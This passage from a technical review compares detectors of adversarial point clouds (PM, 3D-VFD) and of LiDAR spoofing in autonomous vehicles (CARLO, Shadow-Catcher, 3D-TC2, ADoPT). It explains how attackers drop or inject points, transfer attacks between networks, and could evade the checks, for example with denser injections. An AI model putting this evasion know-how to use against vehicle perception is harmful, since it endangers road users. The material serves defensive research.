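The second error probably occurs because both groups lie near class boundaries. A stool that PointNet labels a chair usually has features of both classes, and its scores may be almost evenly split. Small random changes then move the scores back and forth, just as they do for a cloud that an attacker has pushed slightly over the boundary. PM measures only how steeply the scores change around the input, not how the cloud came to be near the boundary. A correctly classified stool with nearly even scores would also look suspicious, so the AUROC against correctly classified clouds partly reflects the victim's weakness too.

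Whether rejecting a misclassified benign cloud is a mistake depends on the purpose. It counts as a false alarm, so a defender who sets the threshold on correctly classified clouds will see more false alarms than planned. Suppose the victim classifies 89.2% of benign clouds correctly, and the threshold rejects 5% of those and half of the misclassified ones. The false alarm rate over all benign clouds is then 0.892 × 5% + 0.108 × 50%, or about 9.9%. But rejecting the misclassified clouds does not lower robust accuracy with detection, because a wrong label and a rejection both count as errors on a clean input.

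Zhang and colleagues expect that a better-performing network would reduce the second error, but they did not test this because they used PointNet as the victim in all their detection experiments. A more accurate network would misclassify fewer clean clouds, leaving fewer for the detector to mistake for attacks, but it might also be easier to attack. In their tests, PointNet++ was more accurate than PointNet on clean clouds but less robust to the shifting attack.

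The victim's weaknesses also affect the detector when benign inputs change. Random rotations of up to 0.3 radians (about 17°) lowered PointNet's accuracy from 89.2% to 77.5%, doubling the share of benign clouds it misclassified. PM would probably reject many of these rotated objects, so its false alarms would rise as the network's accuracy fell.

### Why dropping more points makes an attack harder to detect

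At a false alarm rate of 5%, PM detected 65.69% of the adversarial clouds with 20 points missing, but 54.26% of those with 40 missing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to PM's strong reliance on the victim's robustness.

The outputs fluctuate less once the critical points are gone, and PointNet's max-pooling may explain this. Each deletion removes some of the support for the true class, and PM's noise cannot restore that support because it only moves the remaining points.

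The attack also keeps removing points after the network first makes a mistake, until it has removed the full number. PointNet's accuracy was 89.2% on clean clouds, 83.89% with 20 points dropped and 78.89% with 40. So about half of the clouds that fooled it at 40 points had probably already fooled it at 20, and the attack then pushed them further into the wrong class.

Suppose that, with two classes, the true class trails the wrong one by 0.2 in the network's raw outputs after 20 removals and by 1.5 after 40. By the p(1 − p) rule, a small change in the raw outputs is multiplied by 0.248 in the score after 20 removals and by 0.149 after 40. The same jitter therefore produces about 36% as much variance in the score after 40 removals as after 20. A threshold that catches the cloud after 20 removals could easily miss it after 40.

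A drawback for the attacker is that a cloud with more points missing may look less like the original, but PM has no test for missing points. Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack with 100 and 200 points removed, which lowered PointNet's accuracy to 69.3% and 67.6%, but they published no detection results for those clouds. If the same trend continues, PM would do even worse on them.

### Clouds made to fool another network

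A transfer attack uses a cloud built against a substitute network. This may be a problem for PM, which judges a cloud only by its effect on the victim. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between three networks, with a Chamfer distance of 0.03. The table shows the receiving network's accuracy, in percent, first on the original clouds and then on the attacked ones.

| Made against | Sent to | Plain gradient attack | Attack with momentum |
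|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PointNet++ | 94.6 → 94.2 | 80.3 → 5.5 |
| PointNet | DGCNN | 88.6 → 87.0 | 90.1 → 4.8 |
| PointNet++ | PointNet | 89.8 → 83.0 | 91.4 → 2.3 |
| PointNet++ | DGCNN | 84.4 → 81.6 | 93.7 → 2.8 |
| DGCNN | PointNet | 92.6 → 87.5 | 80.8 → 9.1 |
| DGCNN | PointNet++ | 95.9 → 94.6 | 71.2 → 19.7 |

All of these clouds fooled the network they were made against, but most of the plain ones left the receiving network's answer correct. PM should accept those, because it protects the network's decision, and Zhang and colleagues don't count an altered cloud as adversarial if that decision is right. A detector that looked for signs of tampering would reject them and lose correct answers.

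Clouds from the momentum attack usually fool the receiving network, so PM should reject them, but it might not. An attack on the victim itself can stop just past the decision boundary, where small changes to the cloud change the scores sharply. An attacker who uses a substitute network doesn't know where the victim's boundary lies and has to overshoot it, which may put the cloud where the scores are steadier. Zhang and colleagues also liken momentum to methods for making adversarial examples that survive random transformations. A cloud that survives such transformations well would have steady scores, which PM treats as a sign of a benign input. This is inference, because Zhang and colleagues measured only accuracy in the transfer tests and did not run PM on the transferred clouds.

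Transfer on this scale is unusual. *A Backdoor Attack Against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, which introduced backdoors to this field, cites the poor transfer of ordinary point cloud attacks as one reason to use them. In *Topo-ADV* (2026), six attacks fooled PointNet only 4.4% to 21.3% of the time when made against DGCNN, and fooled DGCNN 6.0% to 24.8% of the time when made against PointNet. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) reports that an older attack, AOF, succeeded almost every time on the network it was made against but 10% to 33% of the time on others.

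Some newer attacks do better. The attack by Pang and colleagues fooled PointNet++ more than 70% of the time, and *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) typically improves on it by 8 to 12 percent. These later tests cap how far any point can move, while Zhang and colleagues limit an average distance to the original cloud. The momentum attack may therefore succeed partly because of a looser limit. The transfer tests also went beyond a distance of 0.02, where some clouds start to look distorted.

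Larger changes generally help an attack transfer. Pang and colleagues found that every success rate rose when they raised the limit on movement from 0.18 to 0.45, but they note that highly transferable clouds tend to be easier to detect. That should be true for a person or a detector that examines the shape, but not necessarily for PM, because a larger change can make the victim more confident in the wrong class.

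The attacker also needs the right type of substitute network, because attacks transfer better from some types than from others. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between PointNet and an ordinary image network by converting handwritten digits from images to point clouds and back. Attacks made against PointNet lowered the image network's accuracy from 99.1% to 60.8%. Attacks made against the image network caused it to misclassify every digit, but PointNet's accuracy on them never fell below 98.9%.

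### What the reliance buys and what it costs

The main benefit of using the victim's outputs is that they relate directly to the decision the detector protects. PM tends to flag benign clouds that the victim misclassifies, which the AUROC figures above support. It can also ignore changes that don't affect the victim, but this is an inference from how PM works, since Zhang and colleagues ran no detection tests on altered clouds that the victim still classified correctly.

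PM also needs no adversarial training set. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues prepared 1,460 pairs of benign and adversarial clouds for each attack to train and test 3D-VFD, and they propose deploying several detectors, each trained for a different attack. PM's advantage is limited, though, because its best perturbation still depends on the type of attack.

Zhu and colleagues object that PM relies heavily on the victim's outputs. The procedure itself requires scores and repeated runs, so no experiment is needed to establish this, although the resulting delay depends on the network and the hardware. Repeated runs are a particular burden if an outside service charges for each query or limits the number of queries.

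PM's threshold is also specific to one network. Suppose a company retrains its network, and the new version produces raw outputs exactly twice as large as before. The predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. But in a two-class problem, if the true class of a benign cloud previously led by 4 in raw output, the variance of the cloud's scores under weak noise becomes about 700 times smaller. A threshold that rejected 5% of benign clouds with the old network would probably reject fewer with the new one, while a change to smaller raw outputs would cause extra false alarms. It is unknown how large this effect is for real updates, because Zhang and colleagues tested PM on only one network. After each update, the defender has to run PM on a fresh set of benign clouds and choose the threshold again.

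## How can a detector work without the victim network?

3D-VFD measures only the shape of a cloud, so retraining the victim network doesn't change its result for any input. It can also protect a remote service that returns only labels. The method comes from steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages. *Passive Defense Against 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Zhu, 2022) described an early version that summarised each cloud in 64 numbers. 3D-VFD, which replaced it, uses 78.

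### An attack as a hidden message

Steganography hides a message in an ordinary file, such as a photo or a 3D model, through changes too small to notice. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect such a message, which doesn't require reading it. The traditional illustration is the Prisoners' Problem, in which two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden inspects. A passive warden delivers a letter or stops it, while an active warden also rewrites letters to destroy anything hidden in them. Zhu adapted this model to adversarial attacks. In its terms, a detect-and-reject defence is a passive warden and purification is an active one.

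An attacker makes an adversarial point cloud by slightly altering an ordinary object's cloud to change the victim network's output. Neighbouring points on a real surface usually lie close to a common plane, and moving or adding points tends to disturb this pattern. A detector can measure the disturbance without knowing how the alteration affects a network.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues had already tried this on images in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018), following an earlier remark that adversarial attacks are a sort of "accidental steganography". In a natural photograph, the difference between two adjacent pixels helps predict the next difference, and an attack weakens that relationship. They used two feature sets. The smaller, SPAM, has 686 numbers, which record how often each small difference follows each pair of preceding ones.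 The larger, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), has 34,671 numbers and uses many more ways of predicting pixels from their neighbours.

Neither set needs the victim network, but Liu and colleagues also built enhanced versions that do. These use the network to estimate which pixels an attacker would most likely change, and give those pixels more weight. Depending on the attack, the estimate comes from the network's gradients or from trial attacks on the incoming image. The table gives the average of the accuracies on normal and adversarial images, in percent, for three attacks on VGG-16, a standard image classifier.

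| Attack | SPAM | SPAM with the victim | SRM | SRM with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one small gradient step) | 94.6 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| DeepFool (stops just past the nearest boundary) | 85.2 | 87.5 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner (searches for the smallest change) | 68.7 | 81.6 | 89.5 | 92.9 |

Access to the victim helped most against the Carlini–Wagner attack, where it added 13 percentage points to SPAM but only 3 to SRM. A detector with rich enough features may therefore lose little by ignoring the victim, at least on large photographs. The method did less well on small images such as those in CIFAR-10, which have 1,024 pixels (32 × 32). A point cloud usually has 1,024 points, so statistics about its surface are computed from equally little data.

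Steganalysis already had a procedure for 3D shapes, described in *3D Steganalysis Using the Extended Local Feature Set* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2018). It works on meshes, which are surfaces made of small polygons. The method smooths a copy of each mesh, measures 31 local geometric quantities on both versions, and takes the differences. Smoothing removes much of a faint signal but little of the overall shape, so the signal makes up a larger part of the differences than of the original mesh. The method then takes logarithms, reduces each quantity to four statistics, and passes the resulting 124 numbers to a simple classifier.

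3D-VFD follows the same steps, but a point cloud has no faces or edges, so the method needs other ways to smooth and measure the object. Several mesh features, such as the angle between adjacent faces, don't exist for points alone. The lack of faces and edges also held back the search for hidden messages in point clouds. *Algorithm for 3D point cloud steganalysis based on composite operator feature enhancement* (2025) describes existing methods as limited to meshes and proposes one for point clouds, which also begins by smoothing the object.

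### Smoothing a set of points

3D-VFD first builds a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. Let A_ij be the weight of the link from point i to point j, with A_ij = 0 if j is not among the k nearest neighbours of i. The relation is not always mutual. A stray point has nearest neighbours on the surface, but those neighbours have closer points of their own. The detector therefore makes the links symmetric by keeping the larger of the two weights:

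W_ij = max(A_ij, A_ji)

From these weights it computes the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix that compares each point with its neighbours:

L = I − D^(−1/2) · W · D^(−1/2)

Here I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix whose entry D_ii is the sum of all the weights at point i. The eigenvectors of L are patterns over the cloud, each of which assigns a number to every point. If u is an eigenvector of length 1, its eigenvalue is

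λ = ½ · Σ over i, j of W_ij · (u_i/√D_ii − u_j/√D_jj)²

A small eigenvalue belongs to a pattern that changes slowly from neighbour to neighbour, which is what "low frequency" means on a graph. A large eigenvalue belongs to a pattern that jumps back and forth between neighbours. Any set of coordinates is a weighted sum of these patterns, so the detector can smooth the cloud by keeping only the t patterns with the smallest eigenvalues:

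P̂ = Q_t · Q_tᵀ · P

P holds the coordinates of the N points, one point per row, and the columns of Q_t are the t eigenvectors.

Take four points in a flat ring, each linked with equal weight to the two beside it. An attacker raises the fourth point by 0.4, so the heights are (0, 0, 0, 0.4). The result depends on t:

| Patterns kept | Smoothed heights | Original minus smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.3 |
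| 3 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With one pattern, the raised point stands out in the last column. With three, the difference has the same size at every point, and with all four it vanishes because the smoothed copy contains the whole attack. Smoothing too weakly therefore risks hiding the attack. If an attack moved every point independently at random, the share of its variance left in the difference would be (N − t)/N. For N = 1,024 points, that is 90% if the detector keeps t = 100 patterns and 12% if it keeps 900.

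Smoothing too strongly is also harmful because chair legs, wing tips and sharp edges have high-frequency parts, so benign clouds show large differences too. The best setting depends on how much of the attack is high-frequency. *LPF-Defense* (Naderi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2023) found adversarial perturbations in the high-frequency content of attacked clouds, which is the condition 3D-VFD needs.

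### From 1,024 points to 78 numbers

The detector next measures the surface around each point, in both the original and the smoothed cloud. The basic quantity is the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. The standard way to estimate it starts from the covariance of a point's neighbours:

C_i = (1/k) · Σ over neighbours j of (p_j − p̄_i)(p_j − p̄_i)ᵀ

where p̄_i is the average position of the neighbours. The normal n_i is the eigenvector of C_i with the smallest eigenvalue, since that is the direction in which the neighbours vary least. The eigenvalues also give a common estimate of curvature, which is the smallest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all three. It is 0 if the neighbours lie on a plane and can't exceed 1/3.

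A third group of features comes from the normal voting tensor, which combines the normals of nearby points:

T_i = Σ over neighbours j of w_ij · n_j · n_jᵀ

When the weights w_ij sum to 1, the eigenvalues of this matrix indicate the kind of surface around the point. On a flat tabletop, all the normals point the same way and the eigenvalues are 1, 0 and 0. Along the edge of a box, where half the normals point up and half sideways, they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and at a corner all three are 1/3. If an attack roughens the tabletop so that half of the normals tilt 10° one way and half 10° the other, the eigenvalues become 0.97, 0.03 and 0. The smoothed copy's eigenvalues stay closer to 1, 0 and 0, so the detector finds a small difference when it compares the two.

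The differences between the two clouds form a table with one row per point and 13 columns. For 1,024 points that is 13,312 numbers, which 3D-VFD condenses in two steps. First it takes the logarithm of each difference, so that a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2. Without the logarithm, a few sharp corners would outweigh a faint change spread over the whole surface. Then it computes six statistics for each column, which gives every cloud 13 × 6 = 78 features, however many points it has. The order of the points doesn't affect these features.

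Li and colleagues used four statistics per column: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). The mean alone would miss some attacks. Suppose 32 of a cloud's 1,056 points are added points with a base-10 log difference of about −1, the other points average −3, and each group has a variance of 0.25. The added points raise the overall mean by only 0.06, but they raise the variance by nearly 50%.

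The final step is an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants. A single discriminant multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights are

w = S⁻¹ · (m_adv − m_ben)

where m_adv and m_ben are the average feature vectors of the adversarial and benign training clouds, and S is the covariance of the features within the two groups. Dividing by the covariance favours features that separate the groups reliably. If two uncorrelated features both differ by 0.2 between the groups, but one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 0.4, the first gets 16 times the weight. Each discriminant in the ensemble uses its own random subset of the features, and the majority decides. Li and colleagues note that the vote is much more accurate than any single member.

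### What 3D-VFD detects

Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on attacks against PointNet. For each attack, they kept 10% of the 1,460 pairs of clouds for testing, which is 146 pairs, or 292 clouds. Both clouds in a pair had to have the same number of points, because points in a denser cloud are closer to their neighbours, which alone would change every local feature. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the number of test clouds.

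| Attack | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting | 80.3% | 75.7% to 84.9% |
| Adding 32 points | 77.0% | 72.2% to 81.8% |
| Dropping 50 points | 52.7% | 47.0% to 58.4% |

Half of the test clouds are benign, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector clearly does better than that against shifted and added points, though the test is too small to show which of the two it detects more easily. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result for shifting to the features' emphasis on local geometry, and they regard an added point as a large perturbation of its surroundings.

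The result for dropped points is indistinguishable from chance. A detector that guessed on 292 clouds would get 146 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(292 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8.5. An accuracy of 52.7% means about 154 correct answers, which is less than one standard deviation above that average, and guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. This calculation ignores the pairing of the clouds, and a test that used it might reveal a slight effect. A true accuracy of 52.7% would still be of no practical use. With both kinds of error equally common, the detector would reject 47% of benign clouds in order to catch 53% of the attacks. (The comparison with PM on dropped points nevertheless favours 3D-VFD.)

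### Why dropped points leave so little trace

A dropping attack removes points and leaves the rest where they were, so a plane fitted to a point's neighbours still follows the true surface. The only change is that some neighbours are slightly farther away. If the 50 missing points were spread evenly over the object, the remaining 974 would be about 2.5% farther apart. Attackers choose important points, which often lie close together, but the resulting hole affects few of the remaining points. A round hole of 50 points has fewer than 30 points along its rim, about 3% of the cloud. *Ada3Diff* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) counts dropping among the attacks that leave smooth surfaces.

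Adding points has a much wider effect, because each new point joins the neighbourhoods of nearby points, and a point belongs to k neighbourhoods on average. With k = 10, 32 new points could therefore alter up to about 320 neighbourhoods. If the new points sit slightly off the surface, they tilt the fitted planes in many of these neighbourhoods.

The equal point counts also hide an obvious clue, the number of points itself. If a system always receives exactly 1,024 points, a cloud with 974 is suspicious, and counting would catch attacks that 78 geometric features miss. But real scans vary in size, and an attacker could restore the count by repeating 50 of the surviving points. This would not change PointNet's output because max-pooling ignores duplicates. A detector could easily find and remove the repeated points, but it would still have to decide whether 974 is a normal number.

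Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and blame their reliance on hand-crafted features. A more basic problem is that a benign object may also have a smooth surface with a gap. Recognizing that a chair has lost part of its back requires some knowledge of chairs, and none of the 78 features describes the object as a whole. The victim network has learned to recognize whole objects, which is one reason its scores can help detect attacks of this kind.

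### How victim-free is it?

3D-VFD does not use the victim network at detection time, when its slowest step, the geometric computation, takes about 0.8 seconds for a cloud of 1,024 points. Training requires one, because the adversarial cloud in each pair is made by attacking a network, which was PointNet in these experiments. The detector therefore learns the traces of attacks on PointNet, which may differ from those of attacks on other networks. PointNet relies on critical points and DGCNN relies on graphs of neighbours, so the changes that most damage one need not be those that most damage the other.

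However, the training network doesn't have to be the victim. A customer of a remote service could train the detector on attacks against their own network and hope that attacks on the service leave similar traces. The accuracies above don't show whether this would work, because the training and test clouds both came from attacks on PointNet. A direct test would train on PointNet attacks and measure accuracy on DGCNN attacks. The same uncertainty applies when a defender retrains the victim. 3D-VFD would classify every old cloud as before, but attacks on the retrained network might leave different traces.

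Zhu called the early version "double-blind", meaning that it did not rely on exact knowledge of the victim or the attack. The claim about the attack is harder to defend for 3D-VFD, which has different parameter settings for different types of attack. Deployment would require a collection of detectors, one per attack, as Liu and colleagues had suggested for images.

False alarms add up in such a collection of detectors, as they would if PM ran all three of its perturbations. Suppose each PM detector rejects benign clouds at the same rate as it misses attacks, which is 19.7% for the shifting detector and 23.0% for the adding detector. If the defender discards any cloud that either one rejects, the combined false alarm rate is 38% when their errors are independent and could reach 43%. Including the dropping detector would raise this rate further and catch hardly any more attacks than rejecting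 clouds at random.

Without the victim network, the detector also depends more on the source of the benign clouds. Its features respond to roughness, so a detector trained on ModelNet40's clean shapes might mistake ordinary sensor noise for an attack. Steganalysts call this problem cover source mismatch, where the innocent files in training differ from those in use. A defender would at least have to retrain the detector on benign clouds from the actual sensor.

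### Learned detectors and other successors

Zhu and colleagues planned to replace their features with a deep network trained end to end to detect adversarial clouds. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such a detector that works on whole objects without the victim network, though several works contain parts of one.

The closest example is a network that Stolik, Lang and Avidan (2022), in *SAGA*, trained to distinguish clean meshes from attacked ones. Their victim was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape and then rebuilds it, and their attack could make it rebuild a sphere as a cube. The detector examines only the input mesh. They used its accuracy to measure how noticeable their attack was, with lower accuracy meaning a better attack, and did not intend it as a defence. Its training depended on a victim too, because the attacked meshes came from attacks on a particular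 autoencoder.

Their attack might evade detectors like 3D-VFD because it changes only the low frequencies of a shape. A smoothed copy would retain most of such a change, leaving little of it in the difference. Attackers can also try to preserve the local surface of a point cloud. Zhang, Gu and colleagues do this in *Curvature-Invariant Adversarial Attacks for 3D Point Clouds* by taking curvature into account. A learned detector could in principle find other clues to these attacks, but it would need examples of the attacks to learn from.

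A learned detector may still need the victim network. *Geometric Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) describes a detector trained on the same kind of clean and adversarial pairs, but for every input it has to remove suspicious points, run the victim autoencoder, and then classify the rebuilt shape as clean or tampered with. Jung and colleagues use such pairs to train a purification module, which learns a small correction for each point that should cancel the attack. The size of the correction might serve as a detection score, since a benign cloud should need little correction, but a small attack might also need little correction.

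*Ada3Diff* contains a score that removes the victim from training as well. For each point x_i, it fits a plane to the point and its nearest neighbours, and then measures how far the point lies from that plane:

d_i = |(x_i − p̄_i) · n_i|

Here p̄_i is the centre of the group and n_i is the normal of the plane. The distortion of the cloud is the average of d_i over all its points. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds from clean clouds alone, so the score requires neither a victim network nor examples of attacks. They use the score to decide how strongly to purify an input, but a defender could instead reject every cloud whose distortion exceeds a threshold.

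Such a rule would have trouble detecting mild attacks, because clean curved objects also have some distortion. On a clean sphere of radius 1 with 1,024 points, the average distance from the points to planes fitted to groups of 10 is about 0.01. An attack that moved a flat object's points 0.005 off its surface could leave it with a lower score than the clean sphere. 3D-VFD reduces this problem by comparing each cloud with a smoothed copy of itself, which has similar curvature. Like 3D-VFD, the distortion score misses dropped points. It would also change little if an attacker slid points along a flat part of the surface, since they would stay on the fitted planes.

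## How are false objects in a vehicle's LiDAR scan detected?

The detectors described so far check a cloud that contains a single object. A scan from a vehicle's LiDAR covers a whole street, and the victim network must find the objects in it as well as classify them. For each object, the network outputs a class, a confidence score and a box that gives the object's position, size and heading. An attacker can inject points that make the network output a box on an empty stretch of road, or hide a real car so that the network outputs no box for it. The first attack can make a vehicle brake hard for no reason, and the second can make it drive into the car ahead.

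A defence can reject one box and keep the rest of the scan, so the vehicle can keep driving, but a false alarm then removes a real object from the vehicle's view of the road. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) accepts that its check will sometimes be wrong and advises that the vehicle should prioritise avoiding a collision. Rejecting a false box may not stop the vehicle from braking, because false points also enter the occupancy grid, a map of the space that the vehicle treats as blocked. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) points out that these points can stop the vehicle even when the network labels them only as "unknown".

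### How an attacker injects a car

A LiDAR sends laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each one takes to return. An attacker can receive a pulse and fire one back after a chosen delay, which creates a false point at a chosen distance. Most sensors keep only the strongest return in each direction, so the false point replaces the real one behind it.

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) could reliably inject up to 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10°. A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, yet 60 false ones fooled three different networks about 80% of the time. The networks had been trained on many cars that returned few points because they were far away or partly hidden, but had not learned that a nearby car in plain view can't return so few.

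In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on nine networks in recorded drives. The more accurate networks tended to be better at resisting attacks that hide real objects but worse at resisting attacks that inject false ones. The researchers suspect that the weakness to injection comes from a common training technique. Much like an attacker, the technique pastes cars copied from other scans into new scenes, often without regard for what would block the laser.

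### Free space inside the box

CARLO, the check that Sun and colleagues built, tests whether the laser passed through the supposed car. It uses two ratios:

f = (cells in the box that a ray crossed) / (all cells in the box)

g = (points behind the box) / (all points in the box's frustum)

The frustum is the widening region of space that the box covers as seen from the sensor. To compute f, CARLO divides the box into cells 25 cm on a side, traces the ray to each measured point, and marks the cells the ray crosses. The value of f is the fraction of cells marked. A box of 4 × 2 × 1.5 metres has 768 cells. If rays cross 600 of them on the way to the road behind, f is 0.78, which is far too high for a solid car. A real car stops most rays at its near side, so the cells behind that side stay unmarked.

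In KITTI, street scans from Karlsruhe, f separated real cars from injected ones completely, even after Sun and colleagues allowed for errors in the boxes, while the values of g for real and injected cars overlapped. But f takes about 100 ms per vehicle and g takes 5 ms, so CARLO decides the clear cases with g and computes f only for the rest. This brings the average down to 8.5 ms per vehicle.

Sun and colleagues tested CARLO on injected cars 5 to 8 metres ahead, with the same three networks as victims. At full attack strength, CARLO lowered the attack's success rate from over 95% to under 9.5%. Averaged over all strengths, the success rate with CARLO was about 5.5%. CARLO caught around 95% of the injected cars, and at least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were false. The few real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away.

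The 99.5% is the share of rejected cars that were injected, not a false alarm rate, so it depends on how common attacks are. For every 1,000 injected cars in the test, CARLO would have rejected about 950 of them and 5 real cars. If only one in a thousand of the same scans contained an attack, it would reject about one injected car and still reject 5 real ones.

### The shadow behind the box

Hau and colleagues found that CARLO did poorly on pedestrians and cyclists, which have small boxes and few points. Their own check, described in *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020), examines the ground behind the object instead. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves an area without points, called its shadow. The researchers looked for shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes and found one for 597 of 607 objects.

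Shadow-Catcher draws lines from the sensor past the corners of the box to find the sides of the shadow. Its length follows from similar triangles:

l = d · h / (H − h)

Here d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the sensor's height. A car 1.5 metres high whose far side is 8 metres away casts a shadow of 24 metres if the sensor is 2 metres above the ground. The check counts only points up to 20 cm above the ground, so that branches and road signs don't affect it.

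Real shadows contain some stray points, mostly near their edges. Shadow-Catcher therefore gives each point in a shadow two weights, one that falls exponentially with distance from the object and one that falls exponentially with distance from the shadow's centre line. It multiplies the two weights, averages the products over all the points and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. It marks the shadow as abnormal if this score is above 0.2. Because the score is an average, a single point in the middle of an otherwise empty shadow can push it over the threshold.

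That sensitivity means an attacker could get a real car rejected by putting a few points behind it. A second stage therefore groups the points in each shadow into clusters. In the tests, 86% of real shadows contained no clusters, compared with 4% of the shadows behind injected objects. A classifier trained on the number and density of the clusters told the two apart with about 96% accuracy.

Hau and colleagues injected a car, a pedestrian or a cyclist into each of 600 KITTI scenes, 200 for each type. The first stage of their check caught 94% of the injected objects and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real ones. The whole check took 3 to 6 ms for a real object and 17 to 20 ms for an injected one. However, the boxes in this test came from human labels, which fit the objects better than the boxes from a vehicle's victim network would.

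Both CARLO and Shadow-Catcher depend on the attacker having too few points. Hau and colleagues say their check is useful only up to 10 metres against an attacker limited to 200 points, because scans farther out are sparse enough to imitate. Attackers can now inject many more points. *ATLAS* cites a laser device that injects up to 4,200 and an electromagnetic interference attack that injects 16,000, while a real car 5 to 10 metres away has about 2,040 on average in KITTI. If an attacker could fill a box that densely, the false points would replace the returns from behind it, so the ratios would look normal and the shadow would be real. Hau and colleagues concede that no defence would work against an attacker who could match the sensor's density.

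### Objects without a past

Even a perfectly dense false car has to appear from somewhere. The check by You and colleagues, called 3D-TC2, uses this in three steps:

1. A second network, MotionNet, takes the previous scans and predicts which class of object should now occupy each cell of a map seen from above.
2. 3D-TC2 places the victim's boxes on that map.
3. It compares the class of each box with the most common class among the cells inside it. If the victim has labelled a box "car" but most of its cells are background, 3D-TC2 rejects it.

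The detector was also tested on nuScenes, a set of drives recorded with a sparser 32-beam LiDAR, by injecting an object about 8 metres ahead of the vehicle in 362 single scans. It caught over 98% of the injected cars that fooled the victim network, for both networks tested. For pedestrians, the figure was 57% with one network and 47% with the other. For cyclists, it was 95% and 46%.

The 95% for cyclists is less impressive than it looks, because a check that rejects mismatched boxes would probably reject most real cyclists too. MotionNet is poor at recognising cyclists and correctly labelled only 1% to 3% of the cells in nearby real cyclists' boxes.

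*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) looks for objects that were absent from earlier scans, without using bounding boxes. It estimates how every point has moved over the last ten scans, with a penalty that keeps neighbouring points moving together, and shifts the old points to where they should be now. It then merges them with the new scan, groups all the points into clusters and deletes each cluster that contains an old point. This removes cars that were there before and leaves injected ones. If enough remains, ADoPT flags the scan.

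Cho and colleagues ran all three methods on nuScenes. The table shows the percentage of benign scans each method flagged and the percentage of attacked scans it caught, for dense injections of up to 200 points.

| Check (victim network) | False alarms | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO (PointPillars) | 47.2 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| 3D-TC2 (PointPillars) | 20.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
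| 3D-TC2 (SECOND) | 19.6 | 98.3 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| ADoPT (none) | 4.5 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 95.2 |

CARLO did no better than chance here, much worse than on KITTI. Part of its high false alarm rate may come from counting false alarms per scan instead of per box. If a check wrongly rejects 3% of real objects and a scan contains 20, about 46% of benign scans have at least one false alarm. But the counting method doesn't explain why CARLO flagged attacked scans no more often than benign ones. Cho and colleagues attribute this to boxes that fit the objects badly or contain nothing.

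Cho and colleagues' figures for ADoPT are somewhat favourable because, as with PM, the settings varied with the type of attack. They used different cluster settings for dense attacks and for sparse attacks of up to 64 points, and chose both by comparing detection and false alarm rates. ADoPT detected 85.4% of sparse attacks, with a false alarm rate of 9.3%.

ADoPT's larger problem is speed. It takes 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. It would therefore raise the alarm long after the vehicle had braked for an object 8 metres ahead. A coarser version takes 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87% of the accuracy.

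Both methods were designed for objects that appear in a single scan. The injected cars in *ATLAS* last for 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds, so a car that goes undetected in its first few scans becomes part of the scan history. MotionNet uses a history of 20 scans, all of which would contain the false car once it had lasted that long. Cho and colleagues suggest keeping injected points out of the history by deleting them as soon as ADoPT finds them, but this only helps if ADoPT detects the object early.

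### A box as a claim

PM treats unsteady scores from the victim network as evidence of an attack. CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and 3D-TC2 instead take each box the victim predicts and use the rest of the scan or earlier scans to check whether an object is really there. These checks don't depend on the victim's confidence, which is an advantage because the victim can be confident in a false box. In the *ATLAS* tests, at least 20% of the false boxes had a confidence above 0.7 for most networks and types of injection.

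These checks also rely less on the victim network. The network runs once per scan, as it would without them, and they don't use its scores.

| Check | Needs from the victim | Rejects | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Boxes | One box | 8.5 ms per vehicle |
| Shadow-Catcher | Boxes | One box | 3–21 ms per object |
| 3D-TC2 | Boxes and classes | One box | 24 ms per scan |
| ADoPT | Nothing | The scan | 2.1 s per scan |

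The times come from different computers. The figure for 3D-TC2 includes the running time of the victim network, PointPillars, based on its published speed. SECOND takes 50 ms per scan, so the total with that network would be about 55 ms.

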